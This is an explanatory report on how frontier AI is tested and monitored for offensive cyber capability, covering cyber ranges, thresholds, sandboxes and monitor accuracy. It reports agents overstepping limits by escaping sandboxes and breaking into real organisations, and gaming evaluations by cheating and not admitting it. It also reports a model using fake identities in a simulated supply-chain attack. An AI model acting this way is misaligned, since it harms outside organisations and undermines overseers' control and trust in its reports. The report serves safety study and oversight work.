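# Monitoring frontier AI for offensive cyber capability and for cyberattacks by AI agents

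## What is monitored, and by whom

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Monitoring them for cyber risk means measuring how well a model can break into computer systems, and detecting when a model, or a person using one, does so. These models mostly run as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. AI developers, government institutes and the people who defend ordinary networks each do some of this monitoring, but none has complete information.

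For years, warnings in this field were about systems that did not yet exist. Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026) dates the change to 2026, when agents working on security exercises reached real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three more organisations whose systems its Claude models had entered without permission (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In one exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

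Criminals have begun deliberately using AI agents to run attacks, through agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that let models carry out several stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cyber defence agency, reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that users include both state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs.

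### Three questions

People who monitor frontier AI may want to know what a model can do, what it does without being asked, or what people use it for. Each question needs its own evidence, and a sound answer to one can be misleading about the others.

Testers measure what a model can do by telling it to attack a target and counting how often it succeeds. AISI's hardest exercise so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older one never did. This is evidence of how well the two models can attack when told to, but it doesn't show whether either would attack anything unprompted.

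An agent commits a boundary violation when it acts on systems, tools or people outside those its task allowed it to touch. Its tendencies affect whether it tries to do this, and its capability affects whether barriers stop it. A violation need not take much skill. In the incidents Anthropic described, Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, without finding any complex flaw. A model with middling scores on a capability test could plausibly have done the same. Skill matters more when internet access is blocked, as it was for OpenAI's agents, which had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get online.

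A single command rarely shows what the person using a model intends. ARTEX, the best known of the attack frameworks, began as a tool for legitimate penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool*. The same scan can be a paid service or a crime, depending on who gave permission. The strongest model is not always the one to watch here either, since cheap Chinese models dominated in the attacker-run copies of ARTEX that the FBI analysed, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. People also remain in charge of much of this activity. Sharma cites an Anthropic finding from September that humans still chose the targets and made the critical decisions while agents did more of the work.

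### How an agent works, and what a sandbox is

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and a list of tools, and runs the commands the model writes. The harness returns the result of each command to the model, which then writes the next one, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the tools included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

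Because every command passes through the harness, an agent leaves a long record of its commands, their results and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Computers and networks keep separate records, known as telemetry. The agent's record is often too long for a person to follow live, so other software does much of the reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

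A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. Isolation is a matter of degree, because many tasks need something from outside. OpenAI let its agents fetch software from an internal package store instead of the public internet, but the store could reach the internet, and the agents found a way through it. AISI's sandbox separated agents from the institute's other systems but deliberately left the open internet available. To judge how isolated a sandboxed agent is, one therefore has to know which connections remain and what they lead to.

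### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, looking for machines and accounts that might offer a way in. The intrusion proper then tends to run through these stages:

1. Entry. The attacker gets a first foothold, for instance through a flaw in a public website or with a stolen password.
2. Higher privileges. The foothold often carries few rights, so the attacker looks for a way to gain those of an administrator.
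3. Movement between machines. With better access or newly found passwords, the attacker reaches other computers on the same network. Security staff call this lateral movement.
4. Theft of data. The attacker copies files, credentials or databases out of the network, which the trade calls exfiltration.

In real intrusions, attackers return to earlier steps and skip others, but the order is a useful guide. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a breach that followed it closely. The agents entered through a malicious dataset, then gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems.

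Agents have not changed this sequence. CISA states that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they target. Hindustan Times reports that the FBI has seen intrusions go from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A defender still has a chance to notice something at every stage, but there is now less time between stages.

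The stages also help in interpreting a test result. Zero Energy was supposed to begin outside the simulated company, but Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The exercise ended once a model had administrator control of the research part of the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about the middle of an intrusion but weak evidence about entry. It is even weaker evidence about avoiding detection. The range had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security lists among AISI's caveats that no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.

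### Who watches what

The developer has the widest view. It can have access to the prompts, the chain of thought and the commands, and it can monitor a model during training, testing, internal use and customer use. Coverage has been uneven. Anthropic puts classifiers and monitoring on the models it releases to the public, but the models in its three incidents ran without that protection. After the breach, OpenAI used automated monitors to search records it already had of the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. This showed that attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of the tools had become more frequent as training went on.

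OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers even models that no customer can use. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed its Astra model at that level in September 2026. AISI concludes from the summer's incidents that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

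Government institutes and outside evaluators test models before and after release. They bring independence and a wider range of exercises, but they mainly see their own test runs. Their verdicts need to be compared carefully. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for developers, concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model took over the AISI network that news reports call hardened. The comparison depends on what each tester had hardened, and how thoroughly.

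Other outsiders investigate after something has gone wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research. Anthropic and AISI have announced plans for METR to review theirs too, which would make outside review depend heavily on one organisation.

Handing tests to an outside company can also leave it unclear who is responsible for what. Irregular ran the environments in which Claude reached the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies: the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew.

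Defenders can see logins, traffic, and changes to files and settings on their own networks, but not the instructions or reasoning behind an attack. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent system had broken in, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios notes that the company could not tell which model was behind them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

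When an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on private hardware, neither the developer nor any other company is in a position to monitor its use. The defender may be the only one watching. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open releases trail the frontier by four to six months.

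### Why testers switch the filters off

Developers usually release models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Testers often ask for these to be turned off. Otherwise, when an attack fails, they may not be able to tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter blocked it. OpenAI and AISI both say they want to measure the underlying capability, and OpenAI uses the result to decide what safeguards a model needs. A score measured with safeguards on would be little use for that decision, and it would understate the danger if someone later found a way around the safeguards.

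Switching off the classifiers does not remove every safeguard. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, which shapes how a model itself responds. They were not the "helpful-only" versions that developers sometimes test, which lack that training.

A test of offensive cyber capability now combines a very capable model, an instruction to break into something and no filter on what the model does, so only containment can stop a mistake from reaching the outside world. Anthropic writes that testing in this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." In 2026 containment failed in different ways at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. At Anthropic the barrier was missing and nobody had checked. AISI had deliberately opened an outside connection so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions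 as a human attacker, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

Testers can still monitor a model while measuring its capability. Recording its actions and alerting a person does not affect the result unless that person stops the run, whereas blocking actions does. In July, AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, but AISI had no monitoring built to follow the exercise as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Mathur reports that AISI also ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the hazard depends at least partly on how the test is designed. Removing access makes the test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools.

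### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works: recall, the share of real cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose agents complete 1,010 runs, ten of which contain a boundary violation. A monitor flags eight of those ten and 20 of the 1,000 harmless runs, so its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. A reviewer then has 28 alerts to read, of which eight are real.

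That burden depends on how rare the real cases are. Anthropic found six runs of concern among 141,006. If that count is complete, the same hypothetical monitor would have caught about five of them and raised some 2,820 false alarms. In AISI's exercise, where 10 of 122 runs went wrong, it would have caught eight and raised two or three false alarms.

Recall is also harder to trust, because calculating it requires knowing how many cases the monitor missed. After the breach, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour its investigation had uncovered. The monitor's recall for behaviour that nobody has yet catalogued is much harder to estimate.

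## Measuring a model's offensive capability and setting thresholds

How closely a model needs to be monitored depends partly on how much damage it could do. Testers estimate this with exercises ranging from written questions to simulations in which an agent attacks a company for days. Developers compare the results with thresholds they set in advance and apply stricter safeguards to a model that crosses one.

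### Questions, flags and exploits

The simplest tests give a model hundreds of written questions and score the answers automatically. A high score shows that the model knows how attacks work, but not that it can carry one out, because a real intrusion involves trying something, reading the error message and trying something else. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute moved on from this format. The institute started by probing models through chat in 2023, then added capture-the-flag tasks, and now simulates whole attacks.

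Written answers are also hard to grade. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, sent 225 attack prompts to each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asking for things like a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. Another language model graded the replies and counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers read those replies and found nothing a criminal could use. The grader had often mistaken neatly structured refusals for compliance. The same check lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 60.9% to 45.8%, so the automatic scores had made two very different models look similar. One person checked the replies, in a single pass, so the percentages are rough, but three other automated graders also rated GPT-4o much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

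A capture-the-flag task is easier to score, since the agent either retrieves the hidden data or doesn't. Each task tests a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts its tasks into levels from technical non-expert to expert, and an expert task calls for about ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time. This shows expert skill in a setting where someone has already made sure there is a weakness to find and isolated it.

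Exploit-development sets use flaws in real software. In *CyberGym* (2025), the agent gets a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step towards an attack. The agent starts with such an input and has to turn it into a working exploit, one that runs code the attacker has no right to run. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and similar browsers, and the kernel of the Linux operating system. To prove success, the agent submits a flag that it can reach only by running such code. An AI judge then reads the record of the run to check that the agent used the intended flaw, not an easier one.

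With two hours per task and the usual software protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. On Linux kernel tasks, however, GPT-5.5 solved 22 and Mythos Preview 12. Wang and colleagues consider success on kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced skill, because a failed attempt gives little feedback and small changes in setup can alter how the system behaves.

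These scores exclude attacks that succeeded through a flaw other than the suggested one. Such attacks accounted for 69 of the 226 flags Mythos Preview captured and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Excluding them makes for a cleaner comparison, but for someone worried about attacks, an agent that gives up on the suggested flaw and finds its own is more alarming than one that follows instructions.

The gap between the two leaders is slightly less certain than it appears. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude-based judge scored its runs, while a second judge built on GPT-5.5 also scored the models from outside Anthropic. The Claude judge agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 58 cases, and in the other two it wrongly gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw.

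Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with widely used protections turned on, such as randomised memory layouts. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, so the protections stopped most of the exploits. A pass on the main test shows that a model can build a working exploit for a flaw somebody has pointed out, but not that it could reach the vulnerable machine on a real network or continue the attack once inside.

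### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges are meant to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Testers record whether the agent finishes and how many steps it completes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

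AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. The earlier checkpoint never finished that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure isn't evidence that it couldn't attack industrial ones.

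AISI concludes from the April runs that Mythos Preview can at least attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has gained access. Neither range had active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on eight simulated networks with 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys. Some of the networks run antivirus software, and in some an AI defender reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. A separate set of tasks tests whether the systems can break in through 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5, the best of six systems, exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, averaged over three attempts.

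When agents failed the web tasks, they had often not found the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that lay two interactions deep in an application and 11% of those that lay six deep. Inside the networks, agents wasted time on decoys, set off traps that imitate real services, and left warnings in the logs. In one case they broke into an internal wiki but never properly searched it for the passwords to the next system. Antivirus software was less of an obstacle, because agents could alter a blocked file and quickly get back in. Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, but they did not test the Astra models.

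Those models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Researchers spent five months developing it, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that reached the end. Mathur reports that an unrelated fault cut one other run short. The median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The five hours in the Anews headline is presumably the time of the fastest run.

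The agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security reports several caveats besides the setup error and the missing security team. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly inside the simulation. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no cloud services, real users or old systems. The absence of old systems may have made the attack harder, since they are often weak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But in the same article, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any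 hardened organisation.

### What ten runs can show

Ten runs is a small sample. If a model finishes a share p of n runs, its underlying success rate could be some way above or below p. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 11% to 60%, and with 6 in 10 it is 31% to 83%.

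| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

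The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower is some evidence of that, but ten runs each on The Last Ones are too few to establish it. A tester needs about 40 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 40 runs would cost roughly $17,000, which seems affordable for a government institute.

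The same caution applies to smaller gaps. Riegler and colleagues cite an AISI report from the end of April in which GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. The figure in the later report was 3 of 10, a change too small to be meaningful. Counting steps gives more information per run, because an agent that stops at step 30 then scores better than one that stops at step 5. On Zero Energy, the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is too large to attribute to chance. Even so, an interval accounts only for chance variation on that range, not for differences between the range and a real company.

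### How fast solvable tasks are getting longer

A time horizon puts different models on one scale. AISI gives every task in its capture-the-flag suite a length, the time an expert would need to complete it. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

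In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. METR's data on software engineering tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

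The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks. The longest takes 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model solves every task in the suite, its fitted horizon depends heavily on how it would do on longer tasks, which the suite doesn't contain.

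### What distorts a score

The largest known distortion is the compute budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the frontier horizon is roughly 2 hours when models may use 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when they may use 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since it is longer than the longest task AISI described in May. Even so, measured capability clearly rises with the budget, and no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

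The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so the measured rate of AI progress depends partly on the budget the tester chooses. With 50 million tokens, the trend across models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter.

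Larger token budgets can be affordable. In a joint study by AISI and Irregular, AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. But each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains on hard tasks became increasingly expensive. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This should fall at first, as agents get enough tokens to finish, and later rise, as the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a threshold lay between those figures, whether the model crossed it would depend on the tester's budget.

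Test results also depend on the harness, the conventional software around the model, which in one experiment accounted for nearly all of the pipeline's success. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a small program and tested a pipeline built around a language model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The pipeline found all nine. They then removed its handcrafted parts, including pattern-matching rules and a prepared set of test inputs. The model alone triggered none of the flaws, as measured by whether its inputs crashed the program, and identified the right line of code for two.

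The 9 of 9 result is not impressive in itself, because the researchers had refined the pipeline against those same nine flaws over five versions. Their argument rests on the gap between the two setups. The experiment never tried a larger model, so it doesn't show that models hardly matter. For evidence from stronger models, the researchers cite AgentFlow, a project that automatically searches for better harnesses. AgentFlow reports that one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. A score attributed to a model therefore reflects both the model and the software around it.

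Giving the model information about the target can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the vulnerable addresses and the type of each flaw, its success rate on web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. Inside the networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it had a map and concrete hints. An attacker who already knows the target could supply similar hints, so the scores without hints may understate what a person and an agent can do together.

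Leaked answers inflate scores. A model may have seen the solution to a public exercise during training, or the answer may be in the test environment. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' scoring code reported a perfect result because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the program. ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject runs that merely reproduce a published exploit. AISI has also found outright cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

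Unsolvable tasks lower a model's benchmark score. Not every ExploitGym task has a proven solution, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, which is 17% of all 898 but 66% of the 239 that any model solved in any experiment. Its success rate on solvable tasks lies between those figures.

A model's unwillingness to do a task can also be mistaken for inability. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for its predecessor, and the records show that it often decided early that a flaw wasn't exploitable and stopped. Liu and colleagues handled refusals differently, leaving 12 of Opus 4.7's runs out of its score.

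Most of these effects make a model look weaker than it is, but the lack of defenders makes it look stronger. A range result is therefore best read as a minimum for the model's skill and a likely overestimate of its success against a monitored network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is fair evidence that a high score doesn't produce disaster by itself. It doesn't show that the skill is harmless, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with filters that were turned off during testing.

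### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of cyber capability that trigger safeguards. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical requires more independence. A model reaches it by either developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help or carrying out new attack strategies from a broad goal.

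In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability at launch, which its system card described as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September, about seven months after it first treated a model as High at launch.

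A developer that "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold lacks good evidence that the model is below it. That evidence has to come from tests that the model fails for lack of skill. The developer no longer has it once the model passes nearly every test, or if the failures might be due to a small budget or a poor harness, even if nobody has shown that the model meets the threshold's definition. For example, AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks can no longer show what Mythos Preview is unable to do. The cautious response is to apply the stricter safeguards and keep testing. OpenAI partly did this in August, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls.

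The safeguards for a High model include filters on cyber requests and restricted access for vetted users. Wang and colleagues tested one such filter by switching OpenAI's default protections back on for GPT-5.5. The model then failed every exploit attempt, and in 88.2% of cases the filter stopped it before it had used any tools. They used ordinary prompts and did not try to get around the filter, so the result does not show how well it would stop a determined attacker.

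A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers had access to the full cyber capabilities.

The rating received outside support in December, when, according to Anews, AISI's researchers said that the Zero Energy results supported the conclusion that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. This conclusion depends on accepting Zero Energy as a hardened target. Irregular's tests of Astra had ended differently, and the evidence can be read either way because the threshold depends on what counts as "hardened".

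### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic has relied less on named cyber levels. Through 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for cyber capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Even so, two months later it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners and did not plan a general release. Anthropic described the model as able to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser.

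The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "critical capability level" for cyber. A model reaches this level if it can give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets alert thresholds so that a test result can prompt a closer look before the model reaches that level.

These definitions require different evidence. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do without people, which a range like Zero Energy tests fairly directly. Google DeepMind's level depends on how much a model adds to what attackers could already do, so a tester would have to compare people working with and without the model. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A Zero Energy result could therefore support a Critical rating under OpenAI's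 definition without fully settling whether the same model meets Google DeepMind's.

A named capability level lets outsiders check whether the developer applied the safeguards it promised. Deciding case by case lets the developer consider more evidence, including how a model behaves and who would use it, but makes it harder to hold the developer accountable. The restriction on Mythos Preview shows that a developer may restrict a model even when no formal threshold requires it, but this approach does not oblige the developer to do so again.

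### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The main argument for letting developers do this is that they can test a model during training, with the safeguards off, long before anyone else has it. Writing the threshold down in advance also makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result when a launch is close. In Astra's case, OpenAI's own process led to the stricter rating, and AISI's later evidence supported it.

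A dispute in June 2026 showed what happens when a government and a developer have no agreed thresholds or shared way to measure how much capability a safeguard bypass adds. Riegler and colleagues recount that a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the directive was prompted by a way of bypassing the models' safeguards that mostly consisted of asking them to review some code and fix its flaws. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong."

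Anthropic later drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for such cases. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool could achieve the same result in an equivalent harness within a reasonable time. This comparison is more useful than checking whether a filter failed. But the proposal again comes from a developer working with its partners, and it is not yet clear whether others will adopt it.

The most obvious objection to a company judging its own model is that it has a financial interest in the result. It can also change the rules, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Riegler and colleagues add a technical objection that applies even to a company acting in good faith. Developers can only measure what their own prompts, harness and budget bring out, and somebody else may get more from the same model. A developer's score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability. Riegler and colleagues want developers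 to publish it as one, along with the test conditions, and want independent testers to have the resources to try to get more from the model.

Riegler and colleagues would also require whoever builds the harness to assess capability, arguing that the builder controls what the whole system can do. EU guidance from July 2025 treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a harness takes no training compute, so it falls below that threshold. The proposal would improve the figures that regulators and buyers rely on, but Riegler and colleagues accept that it would not restrain criminals.

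They also accept that restricting a model gives only temporary protection. How long it lasts depends on other companies, because a threshold binds only the company that adopts it. AISI found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, but that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by only four to seven months.

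## Measuring how often agents leave the task, and why

A model's propensity to attack is how often it attacks when it has the chance and nobody has asked it to. Capability tests reveal little about this because the tester orders the attack. To measure propensity, a tester has to give the agent a different task, leave a forbidden route open and count how often the agent takes it.

The count of completed attacks still depends partly on skill. The share of runs with a completed attack is the share in which the agent tries, multiplied by the share of those tries that succeed. An agent that tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in a quarter of those tries completes an attack in 10% of runs, the same as an agent that tries in 10% and always succeeds. The first agent is more inclined to attack and would do more damage if its skills improved. A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because the agent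 may never have tried or may have tried and failed.

### Cheating in ordinary tests

AISI began studying propensity partly because rule-breaking could distort its capability scores. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. The study used capture-the-flag tasks, which require hacking but limit what the agent may hack. No prompt encouraged cheating.

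AISI had another language model read the record of each run, including the reasoning and the actions, and flag any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many cases it missed.

Every model cheated in some runs, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating rates differed between models but did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI infers that training methods have a large influence. Agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the scoring software for the answer, or attacked machines other than the target, including the one they were running on. Some tried several of these methods in a single run.

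The most striking case came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. That is right only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags. If a share p of runs contain cheating, a monitor with recall r and false-alarm rate f will flag a share rp + f(1 − p) of all runs. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag 17.6% of runs when the true figure was 20%, but 3.6% when the true figure was 2%. Such a monitor would overstate any true rate below about 9%, so AISI's work on false alarms matters as much as its check for missed cases. That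 check may also overestimate recall, because it used cheating that people had already noticed, and subtler cheating could escape both people and the monitor.

Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated was unreliable. They did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it didn't cheat, and counting only admissions would underestimate how often models cheat.

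AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no case where cheating inflated a published score. It reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

The cheating study counted whatever violations turned up in existing tests. In September 2026, AISI published a test of one violation, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target is likely to install. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. They received a summary of earlier failed attempts at their task and could then decide what to do next. The simulation included outside software, which nobody had asked them to attack.

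GPT-6 Astra picked a third-party program, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit it under. It built trust with harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the reviewer accepted the malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that some of the fake accounts argued against accurate security reviews.

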